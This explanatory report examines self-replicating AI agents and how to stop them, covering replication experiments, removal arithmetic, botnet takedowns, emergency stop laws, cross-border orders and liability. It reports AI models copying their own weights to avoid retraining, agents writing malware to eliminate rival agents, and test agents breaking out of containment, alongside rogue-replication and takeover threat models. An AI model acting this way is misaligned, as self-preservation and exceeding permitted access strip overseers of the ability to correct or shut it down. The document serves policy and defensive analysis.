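In all of these experiments, the researchers told the agents to copy themselves. The Decoder notes that Palisade's test measures whether an agent can replicate, not whether it tends to. The difference affects who would be responsible for an outbreak. If agents copy themselves only on request, every population starts with a person who asked, and attribution can in principle lead to that person.

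The evidence is mixed on whether models are inclined to copy themselves. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which more than half of the models tested tried to do so when given access to a group of servers and pressured to keep a service running. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents stating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When they then gave it a chance to copy its weights to another server, it did so in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group. The UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its own tests, although the models' success at replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

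Agents can also write self-replicating code without trying to copy themselves. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* describes a test in which several agents, unaware of one another, each had to translate the same software into a different programming language. When they noticed the conflicting changes, they wrote self-replicating malware within four hours to get rid of the other agents. The malware was ordinary code and did not contain a model.

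Replication therefore seems to depend on the situation, and researchers mostly see it in situations they have designed to provoke it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents did not copy their weights, fits this pattern. Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using agents to automate known attacks. Criminals supply the intent themselves and need only a capable agent, so the experiments bear more directly on that danger than on the danger of an agent deciding to escape.

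### The arithmetic of removal

Whoever starts a population of copies, removing it is a race between copying and cleaning. Suppose the population doubles every *d* days when nobody interferes. In one day it grows by a factor of 2<sup>1/*d*</sup>. If defenders remove a fraction *f* of the copies each day, the population ends the day at 2<sup>1/*d*</sup>(1 − *f*) times its earlier size. It shrinks only if this number is below 1, so defenders need

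*f* > 1 − 2<sup>−1/*d*</sup>

Zhou and Freeman expect a worm on household devices to have a doubling time of days. The Toronto worm spread from one machine to about 21 in a week, doubling every 1.6 days on average, though it probably spread faster at first and slowed as it ran out of machines to infect.

| Doubling time | Copies defenders must remove each day to stop growth | Time to recover from a single sweep that removes 99% |
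|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50% | 7 days |
| 2 days | 29% | 13 days |
| 4 days | 16% | 27 days |
| 7 days | 9% | 47 days |

A single sweep reduces the number of copies only briefly. If defenders remove 990 of 1,000 copies, the remaining ten grow back to 1,000 in 6.6 doublings, or about 13 days when *d* is two. Removing 99.9% of the copies adds only about another week.

Steady removal works better, but how long it takes depends heavily on how far the removal rate exceeds the threshold. If copies double every two days, removing 30% a day would take almost two years to reduce 1,000 copies to one. Removing 40% a day would take six weeks, and removing 50% would take 20 days.

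The formula assumes that every copy is equally easy to find, which is probably its worst assumption. Suppose 900 copies are on office computers, where defenders remove half of them each day, and 100 are on television boxes, where they remove 5%, and each group spreads only to its own kind of machine. On the first day the defenders remove about 45% of all copies, well above the 29% they need. After a week the total has fallen only to about 870, nearly all on television boxes, and three days later it is above 1,900. A defender who watched only the overall removal rate in the first days would think the campaign was succeeding.

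The formula also assumes an unlimited supply of vulnerable machines. A thousand copies that double every two days would infect a population the size of Kimwolf's in about 22 days, and would then have few machines left to infect. Defenders can make the worm run out of machines sooner by fixing those it hasn't reached yet. If they fix 60% of the vulnerable machines and each copy makes as many attempts as before, the doubling time rises from two days to five, and the share of copies they need to remove each day falls from 29% to 13%.

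Removing a worm from a machine may be a waste of time if the weakness that let it in remains. Mirai, a worm that infected cameras and routers in 2016, disappeared when the owner restarted the device, but it often came back within minutes because the device still had its factory password. An AI worm can also look for a second way in after somebody has closed the first. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists measures that would still work against the Toronto worm: dividing a network so that machines can't freely reach each other, revoking stolen credentials, isolating infected machines and installing security updates. Defenders can take these measures without knowing how the worm chooses its actions.

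Copies can be removed only after somebody notices them. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If the number of copies doubles every two days, one copy becomes 32 in that time. Palisade's copies took only 30 to 60 minutes each, so a population with plenty of easy targets could grow much faster.

A model divided among household devices is more fragile than the figures for single machines suggest. Unplugging one box would stop the group of boxes that runs the model with it, unless the group had a spare with the same layers, though 华尔街见闻 argues that losing one box would make no difference to a network of two million. If owners unplugged a random 7% of the boxes, about two-thirds of the groups of 15 would lose at least one. The remaining boxes could form new groups, but an agent would have to organise this while generating 0.39 tokens a second.

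Money also limits copies that run on rented servers. A GPU that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs one or two dollars an hour to rent, so 1,000 copies would cost around $36,000 a day. Ten days later, after five doublings, the bill would be over $1 million a day. If the example agent started copying itself onto rented servers, it would probably run out of money before any regulator stopped it.

### What happened after botnet takedowns

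The closest practical experience with removing scattered copies of an agent comes from ordinary botnets, which police, courts and security companies have been taking down for almost twenty years.

| Botnet | What defenders took over or blocked | Who cooperated | What remained or came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker (2009) | Web addresses that infected machines would contact for orders | Microsoft, security researchers and the organisations that run internet domains | Millions of machines remained infected two years later |
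| GameOver Zeus (2014) | Its peer-to-peer network and backup web addresses | The FBI, Europol, police in several countries, security companies | A new version appeared about five weeks later |
| Emotet (January 2021) | Several hundred servers | Police in eight countries | It returned in November 2021 |
| Qakbot (August 2023) | Its servers and $8.6 million in cryptocurrency | Authorities in the United States and six European countries | Criminals were sending out new versions by December |

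The GameOver Zeus botnet is the most useful comparison because its machines passed orders to one another instead of relying on a central server. This made the network harder to take down, but researchers fed the infected machines false lists of their neighbours, which made the machines connect to computers the authorities controlled. That cut the criminals off from between 500,000 and a million machines.

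In the Emotet and Qakbot cases, the police used the botnet's own control system to send the infected machines a program that removed or disabled the malware. This is the quickest way to clean hundreds of thousands of computers whose owners don't know they are infected, but it works only if the malware accepts remote commands. A worm that makes its own decisions on each machine may have no command channel to capture. Defenders would then have to remove it from each machine separately, or persuade the owners and internet providers to do so.

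AI worms have some weaknesses that older malware lacked. A model's weights are a very large file, and unless the worm alters them, every copy has the same hash. A company could search its computers for the file in an afternoon. The search would find many legitimate copies on AI developers' servers, but there is no good reason to keep a language model on a device such as a television box. A worm that downloads its weights from a public site also depends on that site, and the site's operator could refuse suspicious requests, although copies of popular models exist in many places.

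The botnets returned mostly because people rebuilt them. GameOver Zeus's alleged leader, Evgeniy Bogachev, stayed free in Russia, and another criminal group's botnet, TrickBot, helped to spread Emotet again. A takedown that removes machines but leaves the operators active is equivalent to the single sweep in the calculation above. An AI population with no human operator might not return if defenders removed every copy, since nobody would be left to rebuild it. But any surviving copy could rebuild the population, so defenders would need to be much more thorough than the police had to be with Emotet.

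### Could anyone shut down a scattered population?

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) sets out the pessimistic case. In its scenario, agents get hold of a model's weights, earn money through fraud and other means, and use the money for more GPUs. They spread their work over many small, hidden groups of machines so that the authorities can't find them all. METR found no decisive barrier to such a population becoming very large, though it said at the time that it was not prioritizing this scenario. Experiments in 2026 have since shown that agents can complete the technical steps against easy targets, but there is still little evidence that they can earn more than their computing costs. Spore.fun's agents depended on meme coin speculation for money and mostly died out.

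In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*. Palisade has built a public simulator that extrapolates what would happen if agents could hack and spread as well in the real world as in Palisade's tests. The simulator's results depend mostly on that assumption, which may not hold. Real defenders patch machines, and a population of agents large enough to disturb the internet would give thousands of companies a reason to look for it.

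The pessimists have the better argument when a population of copies stays small and hidden, because nobody can prove that the last copy is gone and anyone can start again from the published weights. A growing population is easier to detect and needs good hardware, which is scarce. Defenders could probably keep it small without ever removing it completely, much as they have done with Conficker.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out what governments would need in place to halt dangerous AI work worldwide. The requirements include knowing where advanced chips are, gathering them in data centres that inspectors can monitor, being able to shut them down, and keeping the weights of dangerous models from spreading. Like off-switches in chips, these measures would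 do little about a small model on a television box, and governments would have to put them in place years before an emergency.

RAND Europe's 2025 report on emergency preparedness for loss-of-control incidents covers detecting an incident, escalating it to people with authority, and containing it. Detection may be the hardest of these tasks with self-copying agents, because somebody has to realise that separate intrusions are connected. Palisade's copies used different folders, start-up scripts and methods of transfer, and the Toronto worm chose a different attack for each target. Two companies comparing their intrusions might find nothing in common except the model, so an early report should include the model's hash and any message that the copies pass to one another. Defenders should also keep one captured copy, disconnected from the network, to learn how it chooses its targets.

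### Last resorts

If ordinary removal failed, governments might consider drastic measures. Michael Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (RAND, 2025) examines three of them and finds none that governments could rely on.

The most violent way to remove copies is an electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the atmosphere can damage power lines and electronics over a huge area. In 1962 an American test over the Pacific, Starfish Prime, put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. Covering even one large country thoroughly would take many explosions, and nobody knows how much equipment would survive. The loss of electricity could kill a great many people, and other nuclear powers might mistake the launch for an attack on them. If even one copy survived in a shielded building, the agent could start copying itself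 again, and people would be much less able to respond.

Shutting down the internet would be less deadly, but no single party can do it. Tens of thousands of separately owned networks pass traffic to one another and reroute it when one fails. Governments could interfere with the systems that direct traffic or translate web addresses, or order operators to disconnect their cables, but nearly all countries would have to take part. Hospitals, banks and the defenders would lose their connections. The copies would survive on their machines and could resume spreading when the network came back, unless someone had cleaned the machines first. Cutting off a single company or region for a few days is far more realistic and helps for the same reason that dividing a network does.

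The remaining option is to fight the agents with specialised AI. Defenders could release programs that occupy the machines a rogue agent needs, or that find and delete its copies. Such programs could work at the agent's own speed and reach devices that no human looks after. Guan and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which defenders adapt the team's worm to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker can exploit them. But a program that enters other people's machines and spreads by itself is also a worm, and its makers would need to be confident that they could stop it. Welchia, a much simpler worm that appeared in August 2003, removed a harmful worm called Blaster and installed Microsoft's security update, but its search for more computers to repair generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks.

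## Who may order a stop, and across which borders

A technician at the German server firm could stop the example agent in seconds, but making the firm do it is harder. The manufacturer in Brazil has no contract with the firm, the police may treat the matter as only an unpaid bill, and a Brazilian judge has no officers in Germany to enforce an order.

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez separates the technical means of stopping a system from the questions of who may order the stop, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. These questions are easy to answer for an escalator, because anyone may press the red button and nobody needs training to see that a person is trapped. Even so, when an escalator near Boston caught a man's clothing in February 2026, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he later died.

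The manufacturer noticed the problem first, but nobody has to act on what it reports. It could complain to a national authority that somebody had infringed the EU's AI Act, but the authority would only have to take the complaint into account. Similarly, a refinery worker who notices a leak may have no right to shut the unit down. California changed its rules after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, requiring refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge order one.

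### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. For each incident, the models read a summary and up to eight reports. Perez then removed 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system.

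Institutions stopped the system in most of the other 241 cases. Companies and other private bodies halted it in 76, government agencies ordered a stop in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut it off in 34. An automatic cutoff inside the system worked in only 32.

The numbers make these categories look clearer than they are. Uber suspended its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian, and Perez counts this as a stop. But Perez does not count a shopping centre's withdrawal of its security robots days after one hit a child, because the harm was already complete.

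Language models made it possible to apply one set of written rules to every incident, and they produced reasons that others can check. In 80% of cases, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but two coders who assigned the categories at random, in the same proportions, would have agreed about 63% of the time, because most incidents involved no stop. Agreement also can't reveal mistakes that both models make. Perez re-read 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen mostly from the harder ones, and changed the coding of five.

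The 80% figure is fairly robust, since it is 82.6% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically. However, the database covers things that went wrong. A stop that prevented all harm would rarely make the news, so the study can't show what share of dangerous systems people stop in time.

Perez's other main finding is weaker. In 632 of the cases without a stop, Perez judged that one had been possible but that either legal authority (506 cases) or technology (126 cases) was missing. But under the coding rules, deepfakes and similar content on platforms automatically counted as a legal gap, and Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Among agents, by contrast, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. Only six of those 30 involved software agents, and most of the rest involved vehicles and robots. The study therefore provides very little evidence about an agent that buys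 machine parts.

Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found binding requirements to stop anything in only seven. Three of the seven deal with the running system: the EU's AI Act, an older Korean law on information technology, and Vietnam's AI law. The other four require steps such as suspending a service or withdrawing a licence. None of the seven covers the servers an agent runs on, the chips or the power supply. Perez reprints the seven sets of provisions, so the survey is much easier to check than the incident study. It leaves out general law, under which a court can sometimes act against a server whether or not AI is involved.

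### The AI Kill Switch Act

No AI law in the United States gives an official the power to stop a running system. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a House bill (H.R. 9917), would give that power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on 23 July 2026.

The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip, $100 million buys 50 million hours, or about 1.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations at full speed. If the price halved, a developer could use twice as much computing before the bill applied.

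A company has duties under the bill only if it operates such a system, or a product that contains one, and offers it to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, counting companies under common control. The bill exempts anyone who operates or supplies the system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

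Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to require these companies to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. While writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and milder measures, such as slowing the system or moving its users to an earlier version.

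The Secretary could order a stop only after a "covered incident", which the bill defines in four ways:

- The system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down, or interferes with one.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
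- It escapes control, which includes pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The last definition is very broad because it sets no minimum harm. A customer-service agent that invented its own sales target might qualify. But the bill lets officials order a stop only after an incident. If they learned on Monday that a system with no incidents so far was likely to cause a disaster on Tuesday, the bill would give them no power to stop it.

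*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the attack on Hugging Face and to the government's order against Anthropic's models in June. The bill probably wouldn't have covered either event. It excludes anything that happens during "structured testing", and in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents were being tested when they broke out. A court might decide that the exclusion ended when they left the test environment, but OpenAI could argue otherwise. In Anthropic's case, somebody had shown how to get around a model's safeguards, which doesn't clearly fit any of the bill's four definitions.

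Under an order, the company would have to act in proportion to the incident, preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the automatic records of how the system ran), notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. The Secretary would check this by audit or inspection and report to Congress. Preserving the weights is sensible because investigators may need to rerun the same model to find out what it did.

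The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. But the bill sets no expiry date for an order and, as Perez points out, no conditions for restarting the system.

Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and breaking the bill's other rules up to $2 million. For a company that earns $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, the larger fine would be cheaper than turning everything off. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order, which is probably the stronger threat.

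None of this would help with the example agent. Its model may not reach the threshold. GPT-4's training, at an estimated $50 million, would have been below it, although the cost of earlier experiments might also count under the bill. Even if the model qualified, the Delaware company doesn't offer it to others, and the German firm rents out a server but doesn't run the model.

The owners of the machines in the network come closer to meeting the bill's conditions, because they run the model and sell its answers. But no single owner is likely to earn $500 million from it, and the bill wouldn't combine their revenues because they aren't under common control. A large company that hosts open-weight models could meet all three conditions even if it had trained no models itself. The model's developer could also meet them if it sold access, but an order would then stop only the developer's own servers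 and leave everyone else's copies running.

Under the bill, the Secretary would have to update the definitions every year, taking into account how developers make their weights available. A later rule could therefore cover smaller hosts, including many small businesses. The Secretary would also have to consider the burden on those businesses.

According to Perez, the bill went to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Moran was its only cosponsor. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted it passed in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January.

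### Stop provisions in the EU, Korea and Vietnam

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar that halts them in a safe state. The developer has to supply it and the deployer has to assign somebody to use it. A deployer must also suspend its own use of a system and inform the authorities if it has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed. These duties don't apply yet, because the amendment that postponed the Act's logging rules postponed them too.

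In Europe, a national authority can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules and endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, but no public authority may shut the system down itself. Recall can include disabling a system already in use, so this is the closest European equivalent of a stop order. The company may have up to 15 working days to comply, during which an agent that places one order a week would place three more.

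Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act calls this a "request", but it is binding because the Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power works best against a model that runs on its developer's servers, since nobody can recall published weights.

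Under Korea's older law, the head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user of the technology to activate an "emergency shutdown" if this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Whoever receives the request must comply unless they have good cause not to. Because the law covers users, officials could make the request directly to a deployer.

However, the Korean government can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so a company might receive a request it cannot carry out. Perez also doubts that a power shared by every agency would work in an emergency, since no agency has the job of preparing for one. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, adds only the power to order an end to a violation after an investigation. It also provides for research into how an emergency shutdown might work, which suggests that this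 is still unsettled.

Perez considers Vietnam's law the most complete. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the state can require them to suspend it.

| Measure | Who can order the stop | When | Would it stop the example agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systems | National authority | The system breaks the rules and endangers health, safety or rights | No, the harm is commercial |
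| EU AI Act, models | European Commission | Enforcement against a model's developer | No, existing copies keep running |
| Korea's older law | Head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | No, nobody is in physical danger |
| Vietnam's AI law | Competent state agency | Serious incident | No, nothing is in Vietnam |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | After a covered incident | No, no party is large enough |

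These laws reasonably don't apply to a dispute over steel, but they would be nearly as weak if the same agent, with its parts arranged the same way, were attacking hospitals. The danger to life would satisfy the Korean and European tests, but the authorities would still have to find someone within their jurisdiction who could stop the agent.

### The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

When officials want to stop an AI model and have no law designed for that, they may use one written for another purpose. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign users, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order led Anthropic to withdraw both models from everyone. Mythos 5 had been available only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. Fable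 5, the public version, was the same model with filters that passed questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker one.

The government pointed to a method of bypassing the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Access returned in stages after Anthropic trained a filter to block the method. Because the order is unpublished, most of what outsiders know about it comes from Anthropic, which opposed it.

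The order applied by nationality because export law covers foreigners. Anthropic could see a customer's IP address and the country of their bank card, but neither shows that an engineer working in Texas is French. An order based on location would have been easier to follow, though people could have evaded it by routing their traffic through another country.

Anthropic could have obeyed more narrowly if it had checked every user's passport beforehand, but that would have meant collecting identity documents from an enormous number of people in case the government one day issued such an order. An order is much less burdensome when it relies on facts the recipient already knows. The German firm knows which customer has which server, so it can follow an order that names an IP address. The machine owners can't follow an order to refuse "the agent that buys machine parts", because they can't tell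 its requests from anybody else's.

### Why an order ends at a border

A country's police and courts can generally use force only on its own territory, but they can influence a foreign company that has staff, property or customers there. A US court could order the Delaware company to stop its agent, and the company could do so by logging in to the German server from anywhere. Borders matter much more when nobody can find the deployer or make it obey, because the authorities then have to approach each supplier separately.

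Courts disagree about how far their orders should reach. Perez compares two cases about Google. In *Equustek* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order to remove a company's websites from search results worldwide. In *Google v. CNIL* (2019), the EU's highest court held that European privacy law didn't require Google to remove links worldwide. Google has offices in all these places, so courts there can penalize it. A small machine owner in a network may have no connection to any country except its own, so a foreign court would have no way to penalize it, even if the court claimed worldwide authority.

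A supplier may also face contradictory laws. After the Canadian ruling, Google persuaded a federal court in California to declare the order unenforceable in the United States. Since 2021, Chinese rules have let the commerce ministry forbid companies from complying with foreign laws it considers unjustified. A host with business in both China and the United States could therefore break one country's law by stopping an agent and the other's by leaving it running. It would then probably obey the country that could do it more harm.

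Asking another country for help is slow, as with requests for evidence. German courts would not automatically enforce a Brazilian injunction, and they generally don't enforce provisional court orders from outside Europe. The manufacturer would do better to apply directly in Germany, where a judge can grant an urgent injunction within days. But it would have to show that the agent threatened its own rights. The manufacturer wants payment for the first order, and switching off the server would mostly protect the next supplier to receive one.

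A botnet case that Perez cites shows how a stop can end at a border. In 2011 a US court let the government take over the servers that controlled the Coreflood botnet, and officials used them to send infected machines a command to stop running the malware. The order covered computers in the United States, so infected machines elsewhere did not get the command under it, although they had contacted the same servers and the command would have worked on them.

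Some governments will refuse to help stop an agent. They may distrust the country that asks, profit from the company that hosts the agent, or want the agent to succeed. An agent's owner can exploit this by choosing hosts in countries that don't cooperate with each other. The agent can even be illegal in a host country, as long as nobody there will act quickly.

### Deciding before anyone knows the source

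A government may have to decide whether to order a stop before it knows whose agent it is dealing with. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND, a US research organisation, that simulated this situation. Participants played senior officials advising the president. They learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

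The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they thought they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks. They could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, so a wrong guess in the first week could have ruled out the right response a week later.

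They therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. This is the most useful result for stopping agents, because officials can isolate a server that is launching attacks without knowing who rented it. Hugging Face did much the same when it removed OpenAI's agents from its systems before it knew whose they were.

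But the participants doubted that the government could carry out a targeted shutdown. They didn't know which systems were vulnerable, which infrastructure to disconnect first, or how to coordinate with the companies involved, some of them abroad. Officials who don't know what to disconnect may be tempted to shut down far too much. Fear of another attack also made the participants favour more aggressive and disruptive measures.

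The exercises involved only about 50 people, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts, and each session lasted two hours. Smith and colleagues also chose a scenario in which the rogue AI was real and the government had identified it within a week. The results are useful for finding gaps in a plan, but they can't predict what a president would do, partly because nobody in the exercises had to live with the consequences of blaming the wrong country.

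### An emergency power over infrastructure

Perez proposes to close the gap in the law with a new power. The agency that oversees an AI system could order compute providers, model hosts and the services that connect agents to their tools to interrupt a particular activity when necessary to prevent serious and imminent harm. Each order would identify the activity, give reasons, limit the disruption to other users, and state the conditions for restarting and who decides whether they have been met. It would expire after a short time unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. Anyone affected could get a prompt review.

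For a split agent, this would improve on the AI Kill Switch Act because it would cover the German server whatever the firm's revenue and let officials act before anyone dies. It would also be much better than the June order to Anthropic, which came without published reasons.

The main difficulty for an agency with the power to order stops is evidence. Suppose it receives 1,000 reports of dangerous agents in a year and ten of them are correct. If its staff recognise nine of those ten and wrongly believe 5% of the others, they will issue nearly 60 orders, about 50 of them against harmless agents. The agency could demand stronger evidence, but it would then miss more of the dangerous agents or act too late. The risk of mistakes is a good reason to keep orders narrow and short. Stopping one server for a day by mistake is a nuisance, but stopping a large model host could interrupt thousands of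 businesses.

The people who best understand the system often have an interest in keeping it running. Perez would give independent evaluators a right of access and let them challenge a company's findings. Perez would also have deployers report serious incidents to the authorities and the developer at the same time. California requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to its emergency services office, but the law doesn't specify what the office should do with a report. An agency with emergency powers would need staff who could judge the evidence within hours.

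Officials also need to know what a stop will do. In 2013, firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked oil train and shut down its locomotive, as railway instructions directed. They had the authority to do this, but they didn't know that the engine was supplying the air brakes that held the train in place. The train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic and exploded, killing 47 people.

Abuse may be harder to prevent than error. A government could call a critic's agent dangerous, or use a stop to hurt a foreign competitor. Court review would help, but a determined agency can get around it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the order because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the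 same effect, and an appeals court later ruled that this was not contempt of court.

Even if Congress created a new emergency power, officials who didn't want to give reasons could again use older ones, such as export controls. The law should therefore require them to use the new procedure whenever they want to stop an AI system, and to publish each order, with a short delay only if secrecy is necessary.

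Perez leaves the question of borders largely open. The worldwide effort against the Conficker worm relied on volunteers, and one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Voluntary cooperation was enough against a worm that nearly everyone wanted gone, but it is unlikely to be enough against an agent that earns money for its hosts.

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is a more encouraging precedent. After the aircraft's second crash, in March 2019, China grounded it on 11 March, Europe on 12 March and the United States on 13 March, without an order from any world authority. Each regulator controlled its own airspace, so together they could make the aircraft almost unusable. But an agent can place orders in Brazil without any of its parts being there, so a country that bans it may have nothing within its borders to shut down.

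Within the EU, if one country restricts an AI system that breaks the rules and the measure proves justified, all other members must restrict it too. This works because they share the same law and highest court. A worldwide version would need governments to trust each other's evidence, and few would agree to switch off their own companies' servers whenever a rival asked.

A more realistic arrangement would leave the decision with the country where the machine is. Brazil would send its evidence to a German office staffed around the clock, and German officials would check it under German law and issue their own order within hours. The Budapest Convention already has a network of such contact points to help with cybercrime investigations. Germany could refuse a request that looked political, which would protect against abuse but also leave some dangerous agents running. If Germany refused, other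 countries could still act against services the agent used on their territory, such as its email account.

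## Who is liable when the parts have different owners

Stopping the example agent would not get the steel paid for. The manufacturer in Brazil needs someone with a legal duty to pay, and that party may have neither caused the order nor been able to prevent it.

| Party | How it may have caused the order | Could it have prevented the order? | Must it pay the manufacturer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware company | Gave the agent the task and the power to order | Yes, by approving large orders itself | Probably, under the contract |
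| Model's developer | Trained a model that misread the task | Only before releasing the weights | Probably not |
| Author of the agent program | Wrote code that garbled the quantity | Yes, by testing it | Probably not, though it may owe the company |
| Machine owners who ran the model | Computed the model's answer | No, they couldn't tell what it was for | No |
| Server firm in Germany | Ran the program | No, nobody had warned it | No |
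| Whoever put a false note in the memory | Misled the model | Yes | Yes, if anyone can find them |
| Manufacturer | Accepted the order without checking | Yes, by phoning or asking for a deposit | It bears whatever it can't recover |

The manufacturer's claim against the Delaware company is for breach of contract, so the manufacturer doesn't have to prove whether the model, the memory or the program was at fault. It would have to prove carelessness to win against most of the others, and would probably still lose, because courts in Germany and the United States generally don't make a careless party pay for purely financial loss to someone it has no contract with.

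A victim without a contract is worse off. Suppose the agent, while looking for suppliers, also got into an unprotected home computer in Lisbon and deleted the owner's family photographs. The owner never dealt with the Delaware company, so she has to show that somebody was careless, or that a law makes somebody liable even if nobody was careless.

### Why the law may need to tell agents apart

Both victims first have to link the agent's action to a person, which Arbel and colleagues call thin identity in *How to Count AIs*. They argue that a court can't assess negligence until it knows which AI system acted and who sent it. Users and developers have a reason to obscure the link, since either could be sued. Starting another copy of a model is also far easier than forging a human identity.

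Arbel and colleagues don't think thin identity is enough. They imagine a legal system that could punish Walmart when an employee commits murder, but never the employee. Sometimes the company should have seen it coming, but often only the employee knew. They apply the same reasoning to AI agents:

1. People who make and use agents can take reasonable care and still not foresee what an agent will do. Checking every step would cost more than the agent saves.
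2. Making these people pay would then prevent little, because they have already taken the sensible precautions.
3. Agents pursue goals and change course when an action becomes more costly. Losing money makes it harder for an agent to reach its goal.
4. A penalty on the agent itself can therefore prevent harm that a penalty on its owner would not.
5. The penalty has to hit the system whose goals led to the harm.

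The last step requires thick identity, so that each unit the law penalises has a coherent set of goals. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame for everything. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both twins are happy whenever either gets what she wants, one can take the punishment while the other keeps the profit, so only punishing both will deter them. A court that wanted to penalise one of forty purchasing agents would need to know whether the forty share a goal.

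The third step is the weakest. Arbel and colleagues support it with an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour when the legal payoffs change. That is weak evidence that the prospect of a lawsuit in two years would deter an agent ordering parts today.

### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal form, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. AI systems would run it, but humans would own it and have to disclose their ownership. The proposal has some precedent, since Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that make decisions through software.

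An A-corp acts only through digital keys. Its owner gives a master key to an AI manager, which can issue narrower permissions called tokens. If the phone assistant in the home-internet story issued tokens to its seventeen copies, one token might let a copy inspect the network settings without changing them, and another might let a copy spend up to $100. A bank or shop would check the token against a public register, and a $150 purchase with the second token would fail.

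Whatever any of the seventeen copies did with a valid token would legally be the A-corp's act, so nobody would have to decide whether the copies are one agent or many. The A-corp couldn't object that a copy had exceeded its role. A copy without a token could not spend the A-corp's money or sign on its behalf.

Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to develop thick identity because they own property. An AI manager has reason to be careful about giving broad powers to a system with different goals, since that system may spend the A-corp's money on its own goals. A-corps whose managers choose badly will run out of money to buy computing. Those that survive should behave like single agents with stable goals, even though no official has measured those goals. This clever mechanism works only in the long run, and victims would bear the losses from failures along the way.

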